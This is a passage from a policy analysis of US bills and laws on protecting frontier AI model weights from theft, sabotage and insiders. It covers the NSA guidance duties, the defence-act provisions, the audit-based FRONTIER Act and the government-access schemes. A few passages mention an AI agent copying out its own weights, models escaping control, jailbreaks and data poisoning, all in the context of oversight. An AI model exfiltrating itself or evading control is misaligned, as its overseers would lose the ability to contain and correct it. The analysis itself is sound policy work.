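The House sponsors talked mainly about China. LaHood said most experts thought the United States was ahead in AI, "but not by much", according to Fox News' *Rep. LaHood says new AI bill directs NSA to create 'security playbook'*. His main example was DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that he accused of using distillation to take insights from American models. In distillation, a developer queries someone else's model many times and trains its own on the answers.

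DeepSeek was an awkward example for a bill about secure facilities, because distillation uses the same channels as paying customers and guarding the weights doesn't stop it. The playbook could still have covered distillation, since the bill counts exploiting public interfaces as theft. Moolenaar was more concerned with the weights themselves. Two weeks after the bill was introduced, he called for companies to train all frontier models in the United States and described weights as the "most sensitive" component of AI systems, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *The U.S. Must Win the AI Race* (2025).

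Kelly argued more broadly that much of the country's defence, infrastructure and economy already relied on AI, which helps explain why his bill covers sabotage and the supply chain. Young wanted the NSA's intelligence professionals to have the direction they needed to protect American technology.

Some of the sponsors' publicity overstated what the bills would do. *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2025) promised protection through "implementing cybersecurity standards". H.R. 3919 would have produced only advice, and companies would have decided whether to implement it.

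### Objections and replies

The most serious weakness of both bills is that developers could ignore the playbook. Mitch and colleagues compared four ways for the government and industry to improve security at AI companies. They rated self-regulation with voluntary government help low on both security and likely compliance. Binding government standards scored high on both but would place the heaviest burden on industry. The researchers worried that companies racing to build better models would see security as a cost that slowed them down, especially if they thought rivals were spending less on it.

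Mahmood wanted Congress to consider minimum standards, set by the Defense Department, for every large American developer. He also proposed voluntary exercises in which the NSA would simulate foreign attacks on AI companies. These would reveal weaknesses that a company had missed or preferred not to disclose. The playbook bills do not have the NSA test anyone's defences.

Supporters could reply that companies do use voluntary advice. Mitch and colleagues note that security frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on outside standards, including RAND's 2024 study and guidance the NSA published in April 2024. But this also raises the question of why the NSA needed a new law to write more. In May 2025, its AI Security Center and other agencies issued further advice on protecting the data that AI systems use. According to Fox News, the center aimed that advice particularly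 at defence organisations and contractors that used AI or planned to. The bills would have directed the center to focus on developers of the most advanced models and given it a deadline.

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the House bill a "first step toward hardening lab security". With Honor Action, a group that works with veterans in Congress, endorsed both bills in *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025).

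Public criticism was sparse. An unsigned analysis, Congress.wiki's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025*, warns that vetting staff and countering spies could be expensive for small firms. This objection is weak because nobody would have to follow the guidance, and few small firms could afford to build the systems it covers. It would be stronger if Congress later made the guidance compulsory. In *Review*, a post on a security blog, Coyle (2025) hoped that a Congress more willing to regulate would use the playbook as a starting point for cybersecurity requirements.

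The same analysis warns that detailed public guidance might show attackers where to look. The House bill limits this risk by asking for only "general guidelines" in the unclassified part. The Senate bill asks for "detailed best practices" in unclassified form, so the NSA would have had to be more careful about what it published. Foreign intelligence agencies probably know the general weaknesses already, and RAND's list of ways to get at weights was already public. Classifying more of the advice would make it harder for small companies to use, because they are less likely to employ people with clearance to read it.

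Coyle saw little in either bill that would provoke opposition. The House bill created no regulatory powers and authorised no new spending, which removed most of the likely Republican objections but left the NSA to do the work within its existing budget. In his post on the Senate bill, Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2026), he was surprised that the text never calls the guidance "voluntary" and predicted broad support once the sponsors had clarified this. He doubted that the Senate would spend floor time on such a minor bill and suggested adding it to the next intelligence authorization. He wrote this in January 2026, after Congress had put a version of the guidance requirement into the defence act it passed in December.

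## What did Congress enact, and what has come of it?

Congress enacted a much shorter version of the playbook bills. Section 6601 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 (Public Law 119-60), which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025, requires the NSA to publish guidance on defending AI against theft by hostile states. It sets no deadline, and nearly a year later the NSA does not appear to have published the guidance. Two other sections of the act cover the Defense Department's own AI and the companies that supply it. One of them, section 1513, could produce something close to a binding standard, but only for developers that want Pentagon contracts.

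### What section 6601 requires

Congress did not create a new programme. It amended section 6504 of the previous year's intelligence authorization act, which lists the functions of the NSA's AI Security Center, and added the guidance to the list. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), takes up less than a page. In writing the guidance, the NSA must identify:

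- vulnerabilities in advanced AI, especially those peculiar to protecting it from theft or sabotage by nation-states
- parts of the supply chain or development process that would help a hostile state advance its own AI or let it compromise AI systems
- strategies for preventing, detecting, responding to and recovering from those states' cyberattacks

The term "model weights" does not appear in the section. Weights clearly fit the second item, because few things would help a rival state more, but the NSA could satisfy the section with a general document that mentions them in a single line. S. 3202 would have required guidance on specific procedures to protect them.

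The law also doesn't explicitly require the strategies to cover insiders. They only have to address "cyber threats", which may not include an employee who copies files he is allowed to open, as Linwei Ding did at Google. The NSA could still cover insiders under the broader heading of "security challenges". The House text was clearer, because it defined technology theft to include insider threats, the exploitation of public interfaces and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as a machine's power use. Section 6601 has no such definition, so the NSA can decide whether distillation counts as theft.

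The table compares section 6601 with the two playbook bills and with section 411 of the House intelligence bill, an intermediate version.

| | H.R. 3919 | House section 411 | S. 3202 | Section 6601 (law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions model weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mentions insiders or staff vetting | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Covers sabotage | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Studies a government-run AI project | Yes | Yes | No | No |
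| Work with outside experts | Required | Required | Required | Optional |
| Progress report to Congress | 90 days | 180 days | 180 days | None |
| Final report | 270 days | 1 year | 365 days | None |
| Unclassified version | Required | Required | Required | Optional |

The missing deadline and reports are probably the most damaging omissions, and the intelligence committees had recently seen officials fail to carry out another instruction. The previous year's intelligence act, which section 6601 amends, required the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Defense to set up a working group on lessons from the war in Ukraine. The Senate Intelligence Committee complained in its *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* that the group did not exist and that the intelligence agencies had been "unresponsive to repeated congressional inquiries".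 The committees gave the officials 30 days to set it up and 60 days to brief Congress, but set no such dates for the AI guidance, at least in public. A classified annex explains the committees' intentions in more detail, so the NSA may have instructions that outsiders cannot see.

The NSA also has wide discretion over how to "publish" the guidance. It may do so at classified or unclassified levels and share the guidance with whichever agencies, researchers and companies its director thinks appropriate, so a classified document sent to a handful of developers would arguably comply. That might be the best way to pass on what the NSA knows about foreign hackers' methods, but smaller developers and the public couldn't tell whether the agency had done the work.

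The law improves on the House playbook in some ways. It covers sabotage and recovery, makes the guidance a standing function of the center, and expressly allows updates, although it does not require the NSA to make them.

### How the text got into the act

Congress enacted the guidance requirement as part of the annual intelligence authorization, which it attached to the defence act as Division F (U.S. Congress, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, 2025, contents list). The House and Senate intelligence committees had each written a bill, and only the House bill contained a playbook.

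According to LegiScan's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the committee approved the House bill, H.R. 5167, by voice vote on September 10, 2025, two days after its introduction, but did not formally report it until November 28. Section 411 of the text posted by the U.S. Congress copies most of H.R. 3919, including the study of a hypothetical government project. The committee gave the NSA more time and told it to consult other departments as appropriate, including CAISI and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau.

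The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill, S. 2342, took a different approach. Under section 607, the AI Security Center would have built a research test-bed where the government could work on AI security with frontier companies and researchers, according to the committee's report on the bill, *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (July 2025).

Negotiators from the two committees agreed on a text that matches neither bill. They kept the House bill's subject but dropped almost everything that made the playbook demanding. They also dropped the test-bed, although a clause that lets the NSA offer computing resources to its partners may be a remnant of it. The final text's references to sabotage, the supply chain and recovery resemble those in S. 3202, which Senators Young and Kelly introduced a month before the president signed the act.

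The public explanatory statement does not discuss section 6601, so the reasons for the cuts are unclear. The study of a government AI project was an obvious candidate for removal, and Young and Kelly had also left it out. It is harder to see why anyone would object to a progress report.

### Has the NSA published the guidance?

The NSA has apparently not produced the work required by section 6601, at least in public, but it is not necessarily late. Under the House committee's timetable, the final report would have been due on December 18, 2026. That timetable would also have given Congress a progress report by mid-June, which section 6601 does not require.

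The NSA covered similar ground in an information sheet in April 2024, long before section 6601. The agency told organisations to encrypt model weights and keep the encryption keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device, according to IT Brew's *NSA rolls out security guidance for companies using AI systems* (2024). Encryption protects the weights in storage, but a company generally has to decrypt them to run the model. An intruder on the machines that serve customers may therefore still be able to copy them unless special hardware protects them there too.

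In March 2026 the NSA issued guidance on the AI supply chain, which it defined broadly to include training data, models, software, hardware and outside services. CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* lists poisoned data and the extraction of data from models among the risks the guidance covers. The guidance overlaps with the second item in section 6601, but it is not a plan for stopping a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model.

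On October 20, the NSA (2026) released the newest guidance with CISA, CAISI and others. It covers incidents during training and testing in which AI agents do things their users did not intend. One example is an agent that moves sensitive data to an unauthorised system. That could include a model copying out its own weights, the danger MIRI raised in 2024, though here the threat comes from the model rather than a hostile state.

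Readers looking for the guidance may need the AI Security Center's new name, the Super Intelligence Security Center. The federal government has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). The change does not affect section 6601, which places the duty on the NSA's director.

The center's usual audience may matter more. NSA's web page *Super Intelligence Security Center* gives the center's mission as promoting secure AI in national security systems and the defence industrial base (the military's suppliers). That base includes frontier developers with defence contracts, but a developer without any might not expect to hear from the center.

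A reorganisation could also slow the work. In September 2026 the NSA began replacing its directorates with five "mission centers", including one for cybersecurity and one for AI. In *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, Matishak (2026) reported that it was unclear what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which houses the AI security office. Officials told Matishak that the agency's leaders knew the rapid change would "break things".

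### Section 1512: the Pentagon's own AI

Section 1512 requires the Defense Department to write a cybersecurity policy for the AI it uses. Unlike section 6601, it sets firm deadlines. The policy was due 180 days after enactment, on June 16, 2026, and a report to the armed services committees on the department's AI security was due by August 31.

AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) lists the threats that the policy must address. Some relate to theft, including data leakage and model extraction, also called distillation. Several have little to do with theft, such as jailbreaks, which bypass a model's safeguards, and serialization attacks, which hide malicious code in the file that stores a model. The policy must also cover supply-chain attacks and set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems.

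These duties fall on the department, not on developers. They could still help protect a developer's weights if the department holds a copy on its own networks, because thieves could target that copy too. The section also requires the department to tell Congress what further powers or money it needs to carry out the policy, which could lead to new legislation. It does not require the department to publish the policy or the report, so outsiders might not learn of a missed deadline.

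### Section 1513: a binding standard by contract?

Section 1513 is the only one of the three provisions aimed at private companies. The Defense Department must work with industry and academics on a framework of physical and cyber security standards for AI, then apply the standards to its contractors. *The NDAA*, a commentary on the act's AI provisions (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), explains that the framework must cover insider threats, poisoned data and tampering by adversaries. The requirements must be "risk-based", so they should be stricter where the danger to national security is greater.

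Congress told the department to draw on NIST's existing security publications and to build on its own frameworks, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. Under that programme, defence contractors must show that they meet set security standards, in some cases by passing an outside assessment. The programme was designed to protect government information that contractors hold. The weights of a commercial model belong to the developer, so applying similar rules to them would go considerably beyond that purpose.

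To put the standards into effect, the department must amend its procurement regulations "or take other similar action". The standards would then apply to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI, which could include a cloud company that stores a model's weights as well as the developer that trained the model.

The requirements would largely amount to a binding standard for a company with a Pentagon contract. A supplier that broke the terms could lose the work, and one that falsely certified its compliance could face damages under the False Claims Act, which penalises fraud against the government. A company with no Pentagon business would have no duty to comply, and an existing supplier could escape the requirements by giving up its contracts. The relationship can also break down for other reasons. Basumallik and colleagues mention, for example, a February 2026 dispute over contract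 terms between the Pentagon and Anthropic. If a developer left the programme, its contractual duty to protect its weights would presumably end too, however dangerous the model was.

A second problem is that a developer may run the same model for the Pentagon and for the public. If the contract covered only the machines that serve the Pentagon, a thief could take identical weights from the commercial servers. Section 1513 is meant to reduce the department's own risk from using AI, which could justify such a narrow clause. But the section also refers to development and storage, which would support a clause covering the weights wherever the company keeps them. The choice between these clauses probably matters more for weight security than any technical detail in the framework.

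The department must also weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Basumallik and colleagues expect it to lean towards speed. They point to a January 9, 2026 strategy memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. In June, a presidential memorandum gave the department 120 days to revise its procurement so it could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. With more vendors, any security clause would cover more companies, but the pressure to sign them up quickly is also a reason to keep its requirements light.

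The department had not finished the framework when Basumallik and colleagues wrote in July 2026. The only date they list for section 1513 is June 16, when the department owed the congressional defence committees a status update, and they treat the framework as still pending. Until the department changes its regulations or contracts, section 1513 binds the department but not developers.

### What is still pending

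The most detailed pending measure is the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), S. 4615, which the committee sent to the full Senate on May 20, 2026. Under section 701, the NSA's AI Security Center would run a three-year pilot programme to share intelligence about foreign threats with AI companies. The information could cover break-ins, sabotage and attempts to extract a model's abilities without permission.

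This would help companies in a way that general advice to watch their networks cannot, because staff who are warned that a particular group is trying to get in know what to look for now. The pilot would be open only to companies that already supply AI to the Defense Department or an intelligence agency. The bill also requires each participant to be a US citizen, which is an odd test for a company and may be a drafting mistake.

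The pilot could give companies a mild incentive to improve their defences, because the NSA could consider their security when choosing participants. But the bill bars the sharing programme from setting "standards, requirements, or best practices" for AI development or deployment.

Section 704 revives the test-bed that negotiators dropped in 2025. Outside researchers would get subsidised access, and developers could agree to have their models tested there before release. The NSA would then give those developers non-binding guidance on security threats to their models and on ways foreign actors might misuse them.

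The drafters seem not to have taken account of section 6601. Section 6601 and the Senate text both insert a new paragraph (3) and a new subsection (d) at the same points in section 6504. If Congress passed the Senate text as it stands, the cross-references in the existing guidance duty would point to the test-bed. The Senate text also directs the NSA to use resources provided under Executive Order 14110, which has been revoked, so the provision may be old text that nobody updated. The mistakes are easy to fix, and the guidance duty would probably survive them.

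The same bill would make it easier to prosecute thieves. The test for economic espionage is now benefit to a foreign government or an entity tied to one. Section 811 would broaden it to cover any advantage to them or any harm to the United States. It would also count every organisation domiciled in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea as a "foreign instrumentality", even if the state did not control it. The committee proposed this three months before Judge Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions. In a future case like Ding's, intending to help a Chinese start-up might be enough to meet the test.

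Section 811 would also make it a crime to knowingly send a trade secret abroad without authorisation, punishable by up to five years in prison. A convicted organisation would face a fine of at least three times the secret's value to the victim, including the research costs the organisation had avoided. If a court valued stolen weights at the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train, the fine would start at $234 million. That might deter a company with American assets, but it would do little to deter a foreign intelligence service. None of these changes would require developers to protect their weights.

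The House Intelligence Committee has approved its own bill for 2027, which would spend much more on giving intelligence agencies access to frontier models, as ExecutiveGov reported. If Congress follows the previous year's pattern, the two committees will negotiate a joint text and attach it to the defence act. Provisions can change a lot at that stage, as Section 6601 did.

The 2027 defence bill was under negotiation in July 2026. Basumallik and colleagues report that the House and Senate versions contained provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Defense Department, on AI agents and on competition among suppliers. None of the provisions they describe would require developers in general to secure their weights. They also thought the bill might include another attempt to override state AI laws, after Congress dropped one shortly before passing the 2026 act. They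 advised Congress to set realistic but prompt deadlines and to require briefings where it would otherwise not know what an agency was doing, neither of which section 6601 does.

A separate House bill, H.R. 9363, would give NIST's voluntary work on AI security a basis in law. That would make the work harder for a later administration to abandon than if it rested on executive policy alone. The bill passed committee 29 to 0 in June 2026. Unanimity is easier to reach on a bill that puts no duties on developers than on proposals such as the draft Great American AI Act, which would subject them to audits. H.R. 9363 and the 2027 authorization bills will all lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes them by then.

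## Which bills let developers write their own weight security rules under audit?

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill from July, would have frontier developers write and publish their own safety rules and hire outside auditors to check them. Both come from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, though Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte. The July text requires developers to explain how they protect their weights and lets the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for the explanation, but it does not specify how secure the weights must be.

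### The California template

The approach depends on a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how a developer will manage catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, already requires large developers to write, publish and follow such a framework. It must describe the developer's cybersecurity practices for securing "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

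SB 53 lets each developer choose the security practices in its framework and legally requires the developer to follow them, but it sets no minimum standard for those practices. One company might promise to encrypt its weights and let only 50 named engineers handle them, while another might promise little more than passwords and a firewall.

The clause covers theft by hackers, but also acts by "internal" parties, including employees like Linwei Ding, and "modification", which includes sabotage. "Unreleased" is less clear, because a company that sells access to a model has released it in the everyday sense but kept the weights to itself. The sensible reading is that weights remain unreleased until the company publishes them, because otherwise the duty would end as soon as customers could use the model.

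SB 53 does not require an outside audit, so Californians depend mainly on companies' own accounts and on whistleblowers, whom the law protects. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but unauthorised access to weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. Obernolte and Trahan kept the framework, added audits and dropped the injury condition.

### The June draft

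Obernolte and Trahan released their 269-page draft on June 4, 2026, with four cosponsors. It would have required large developers to write and carry out plans to address risks before they released new models, and to report critical safety incidents to CAISI, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a critical safety incident to include accessing, modifying or copying out a frontier model's weights without authorisation.

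Independent verification organizations (IVOs), private auditors licensed by the government, would have done the outside checks. They would have checked whether a developer was complying with the act's rules on transparency and audits, and judged whether its framework and safeguards were good enough. The audits would have taken place twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). CAISI would have analysed the reports and used them to develop guidelines and best practices.

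CAISI would also have written voluntary standards for securing AI systems against threats including model extraction, tampering and data leakage. The draft's list of threats closely resembles the one Congress gave the Pentagon in section 1512 of the defence act. A separate item covers voluntary standards for data centre and hardware security. Developers could have ignored all of these standards, although an IVO might well have used them to judge whether a framework was good enough.

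Section 321 calls for a report on "model weight, data center, and open source security". The report would not by itself oblige developers to do anything, and it would probably partly overlap with the NSA guidance that section 6601 already requires. The section belongs to the draft's cybersecurity title, which also renews the legal protections for companies that share information about cyberattacks. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) described those protections in June as due to expire at the end of the fiscal year, so Congress apparently extended them after they lapsed in January.

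Most of the opposition concerned the draft's preemption provision, which would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. More than 200 legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it, according to Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Preemption would probably have replaced SB 53's clause on weight security with the federal rules and prevented other states from adopting stricter ones.

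### The July bill's rule on weights

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with the same four colleagues, two from each party, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The House referred it to two committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no further action.

Section 4 of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, a requirement worded almost identically to the one in SB 53. The framework must describe how the developer carries out "Cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". Developers would have to comply within a year of enactment or within 90 days of first meeting the bill's size thresholds, whichever is later.

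"Nonpublic" is better than California's "unreleased" because it plainly covers a model that customers can use but cannot download. The federal clause leaves out "internal or external parties", which probably makes little difference, since an employee who copies weights without permission has still made an unauthorised transfer. But the omission would make it slightly easier for a developer to defend a framework that dealt only with outside hackers. Neither clause clearly covers an intruder who runs a model on the developer's own servers without copying or changing it.

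A developer must also explain in its framework how it incorporates "widely-accepted" national, international and industry practices. It might, for example, commit to one of RAND's security levels, or to the NSA's guidance once the agency publishes it. But the bill does not require any specific practice.

Developers would review their frameworks at least once a year and update them if they thought it appropriate. A developer that made a significant change would have 30 days to publish a justification but would not need anyone's approval. A company that found its promised protections too expensive could therefore weaken them, provided the new framework still met the government's minimum.

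A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set that minimum. Section 3(b) gives the Under Secretary 180 days from enactment to issue regulations setting "minimum requirements" for frameworks. The regulations must address every item on the bill's list, including weight security, and the Under Secretary must review them every year. S. 5616 set no such deadlines for CISA.

It is uncertain how much the regulations would achieve. The Under Secretary could require every framework to include defences against organised crime and insiders, roughly level 3 on RAND's scale, or could merely require a chapter on weights that covers certain topics. The text allows either because the minimum requirements apply to a document, and the bill lists what that document must explain. Section 4, which contains the developers' duty and the fines for breaking it, doesn't mention the minimum requirements,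 so a company that fell short of them might dispute whether it had broken that section.

### Two kinds of audit

In the June draft, the same IVO checked a developer's compliance and judged whether its safeguards were adequate. The July bill separates these two tasks. Every large developer would need a compliance audit, but only very large ones would need an IVO to assess whether their framework and safeguards were adequate.

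| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the developer following its own framework? | Are the framework and the safeguards adequate? |
| Developers covered | Large and very large | Very large only |
| Who does it | An independent third party, with no licence required | An IVO licensed by the Under Secretary |
| How often | Every year | Reports at least every six months |
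| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report | A summary and a redacted report |

The compliance auditor would need experience with people who have "technical expertise in the safety of frontier models". This is an odd qualification for checking weight security, since someone good at testing whether a model will help with a bioweapon may know little about keeping hackers out of a data centre. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would have the right to see the relevant records and systems and to interview staff, but the developer could require the auditor to work on site and take nothing away, which would help keep details of the company's defences from leaking.

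To get a licence, an IVO would have to submit a plan for carrying out assessments and show that it was independent of the AI industry. It could subcontract part of an assessment, for instance to penetration testers who would try to reach the weights. The developer would have 14 days after each report to describe its response to the IVO's recommendations. The IVO would then have a week to give an opinion on whether the response was enough, and the developer would have to send that opinion to the Under Secretary. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, including after a theft.

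An IVO would judge whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore pass with weaker protection than an equally dangerous but less useful one.

The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out one of the main reasons for guarding weights, which is to stop a foreign government from stealing them to help its own AI industry catch up. The risk must be of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving a model that helps to create a weapon, acts without meaningful human oversight in certain harmful ways, or escapes control. An IVO could consider what terrorists might do with stolen weights, since the bill expressly covers risks from how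 a developer stores a model. But theft by a foreign government trying to catch up might not cause any of these harms. The developer would still have to follow its own rules on weights, but the IVO would have little basis for calling those rules inadequate against that kind of theft.

### Reporting a theft

The July bill keeps the June draft's broad definition of a critical safety incident, which includes unauthorised access to weights even if nobody is hurt. Every frontier developer, including those too small to need a framework, must report such an incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it has happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

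The deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, which could matter if investigators still had a chance to find the copies. But it starts only when the developer has evidence of a theft, and RAND's researchers warned that a company might not notice one. The bill does not require developers to install monitoring that detects copying, although a framework could include it.

The reports would also need protection. The Under Secretary must restrict them to staff who need to see them, but state attorneys general could also opt in to receive them. A report need not describe how the thief got in. If the Under Secretary asked for that detail in regulations, information about a weakness the developer had not yet fixed could end up in many state offices. The bill allows, but does not require, the Under Secretary to write rules for sending reports to the states securely.

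### From the draft to Trahan's revision

The July bill was much shorter than the June draft because Obernolte and Trahan kept mainly the rules for frontier developers. They appear to have dropped the report on weight security. King writes that they also narrowed preemption to new state rules on matters such as auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models. He quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who had considered the June draft "net-negative as written" but called the FRONTIER Act the best AI safety bill anyone had introduced. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes independent audits of AI companies, praised the narrower preemption and the "strong auditing provisions" in a statement on Capitol Releases.

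By early December, Trahan had a revised version. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, it still relies on IVOs and puts a new regulator in the Commerce Department. It does not override stronger state laws, so a state such as California could require better weight security than the federal government does. Hashim and colleagues call it less prescriptive than two other new proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, with "no binding federal safety standards".

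This description is hard to reconcile with the July bill, which had the Under Secretary set minimum requirements by regulation. Trahan may have removed that power, or she may have kept it and Hashim and colleagues may not consider rules about a framework's contents to be safety standards. Without the minimum, companies below the very large tier could set their own level of protection for weights, and nobody would be responsible for judging whether it was high enough.

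Obernolte is "not formally on the new bill", and Hashim and colleagues do not say why. Preemption may be part of the reason, since both versions he co-led would have overridden some state laws, while the revised bill leaves stronger state laws alone. Trahan said she was still talking to him. Without him, her bill has no Republican sponsor, while the SAFE AI Act has one.

Some developers may have auditors before Congress passes a bill. The same article reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. It does not mention whether the auditors will examine how developers protect their model weights.

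### The argument over self-written rules

King argues that Congress should not write today's technical standards into law, because AI changes so quickly that they would soon be wrong or irrelevant. Under the FRONTIER Act, IVOs could change their methods without waiting for an amendment. He also expects the work to attract people such as former AI company engineers and insurance industry veterans. IVOs would compete for clients, and the Commerce Department could revoke the licence of any IVO that did biased or careless work. The idea resembles the "regulatory markets" that legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed in 2023, in which the government sets goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill for similar reasons.

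King does not discuss weights, but his point about flexibility applies to them, not least because the right defences depend partly on how a company has built its data centres. Congress could get that flexibility by having an agency write binding standards, as in S. 5616, so King's argument about obsolescence does not show that companies should write the rules instead.

For that, he has to rely on his claim that private specialists would do the job better. This is plausible for tests of what a model can do, where the methods are new and much of the expertise is in industry, but less convincing for weight security. The government has decades of experience protecting secrets from foreign intelligence services, and the NSA knows things about those services' methods that a private auditor would not. The July bill's sections on frameworks and audits give neither the NSA nor CISA a role.

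The main objection to self-written rules is that companies would choose their own standards, and an audit that checks compliance with those standards might encourage them to choose weak ones. Suppose one developer promises to withstand the most capable state hackers and falls short, while another promises ordinary commercial security and delivers it. The auditor would report violations at the first company and none at the second, even if the first company's weights were safer.

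King accepts that the compliance audit does not examine a framework's merits in any detail, but thinks this is appropriate for companies below the top tier. He compares it to a professor checking that a student has answered the question, which takes far less time than judging the argument. The comparison works less well for weight security, because a foreign government that wants a frontier model can pick the developer with the weakest defences, which may well be a company that needs only the lighter audit.

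For the largest developers, the IVO's assessment is a better answer to the objection, because someone outside the company would judge whether its defences were good enough. But the developer would choose and pay the IVO. King writes that no developer would want an IVO that charged more or had a reputation for being slow or incompetent. A thorough security assessment is often slow and expensive, so competition could favour less thorough IVOs.

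The threat of losing a licence is meant to prevent this. Under the July bill, the Under Secretary would generally have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended a fix. With weights, the failure may never be discovered, because a successful thief has good reason to keep quiet. Penetration tests would help by revealing weak defences before a thief does. The bill allows IVOs to use these tests but does not itself require them, though it lets the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for assessments.

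The section on IVOs requires a developer to describe its response to each recommendation, but not necessarily to fix every weakness found. Regulations would specify when a fix is mandatory.

Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but warns that oversight will start too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. For example, an auditor who arrives months after an employee copied weight files can find out what happened only if the company logged who opened them. The bill requires developers to keep audit reports for years, but its audit rules do not specifically require access logs.

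Employees could fill some of these gaps because they often know when a company is ignoring its own security rules. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the July bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially, which would cover an employee who knew that someone had stolen the weights, but not clearly one who knew only that the company had stopped enforcing its access controls. The June draft included a section protecting whistleblowers from retaliation.

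The Under Secretary could use the power to set minimum requirements to address much of the objection that companies would set their own standards. The regulations could name the kinds of attacker that every developer's defences must withstand and let developers choose their methods. That would keep most of the flexibility King wants and give compliance auditors a firmer standard to check against than a company's own promises.

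## How do bills that give the government access to frontier models treat the security of the weights?

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would have outside evaluators, many of them federal officials, test frontier models, usually before release. Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act, S. 5061, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model's weights before launch but contains almost no rules on how the NSA should protect them. President Trump's voluntary scheme, from a few weeks earlier, sets firmer conditions on paper. Some newer proposals would send evaluators into the companies, which could reduce the need for government copies of the weights.

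### The voluntary scheme

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design a way for developers to show the government their most capable models early. The NSA would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models to cover. Developers could give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before sharing them with "trusted partners", which are outside organisations that get early access partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

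The order does not mention weights, and "access" could mean a full copy of the model or only the ability to send it questions as a customer would. Either way, the government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on cybersecurity, insider risk, confidentiality and use. The insider risk requirement matters because a government employee or contractor could copy weights, as a company's engineer could.

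The order does not define "appropriate", so the strength of these conditions depends on the agencies. It also creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court. A developer's main protection is that it can refuse to take part until it is satisfied with the government's security. The conditions apply only to the government's access, and the clause on trusted partners contains nothing similar.

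The order's stated aims include protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but it does not require developers to secure anything. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. Most of the order's specific instructions, such as those on defending government networks and finding software flaws, concern attacks that use AI.

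The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, but the scheme may have become less voluntary in practice since June. Hashim and colleagues wrote in December that a bill requiring government approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

### What Warner's bill would require

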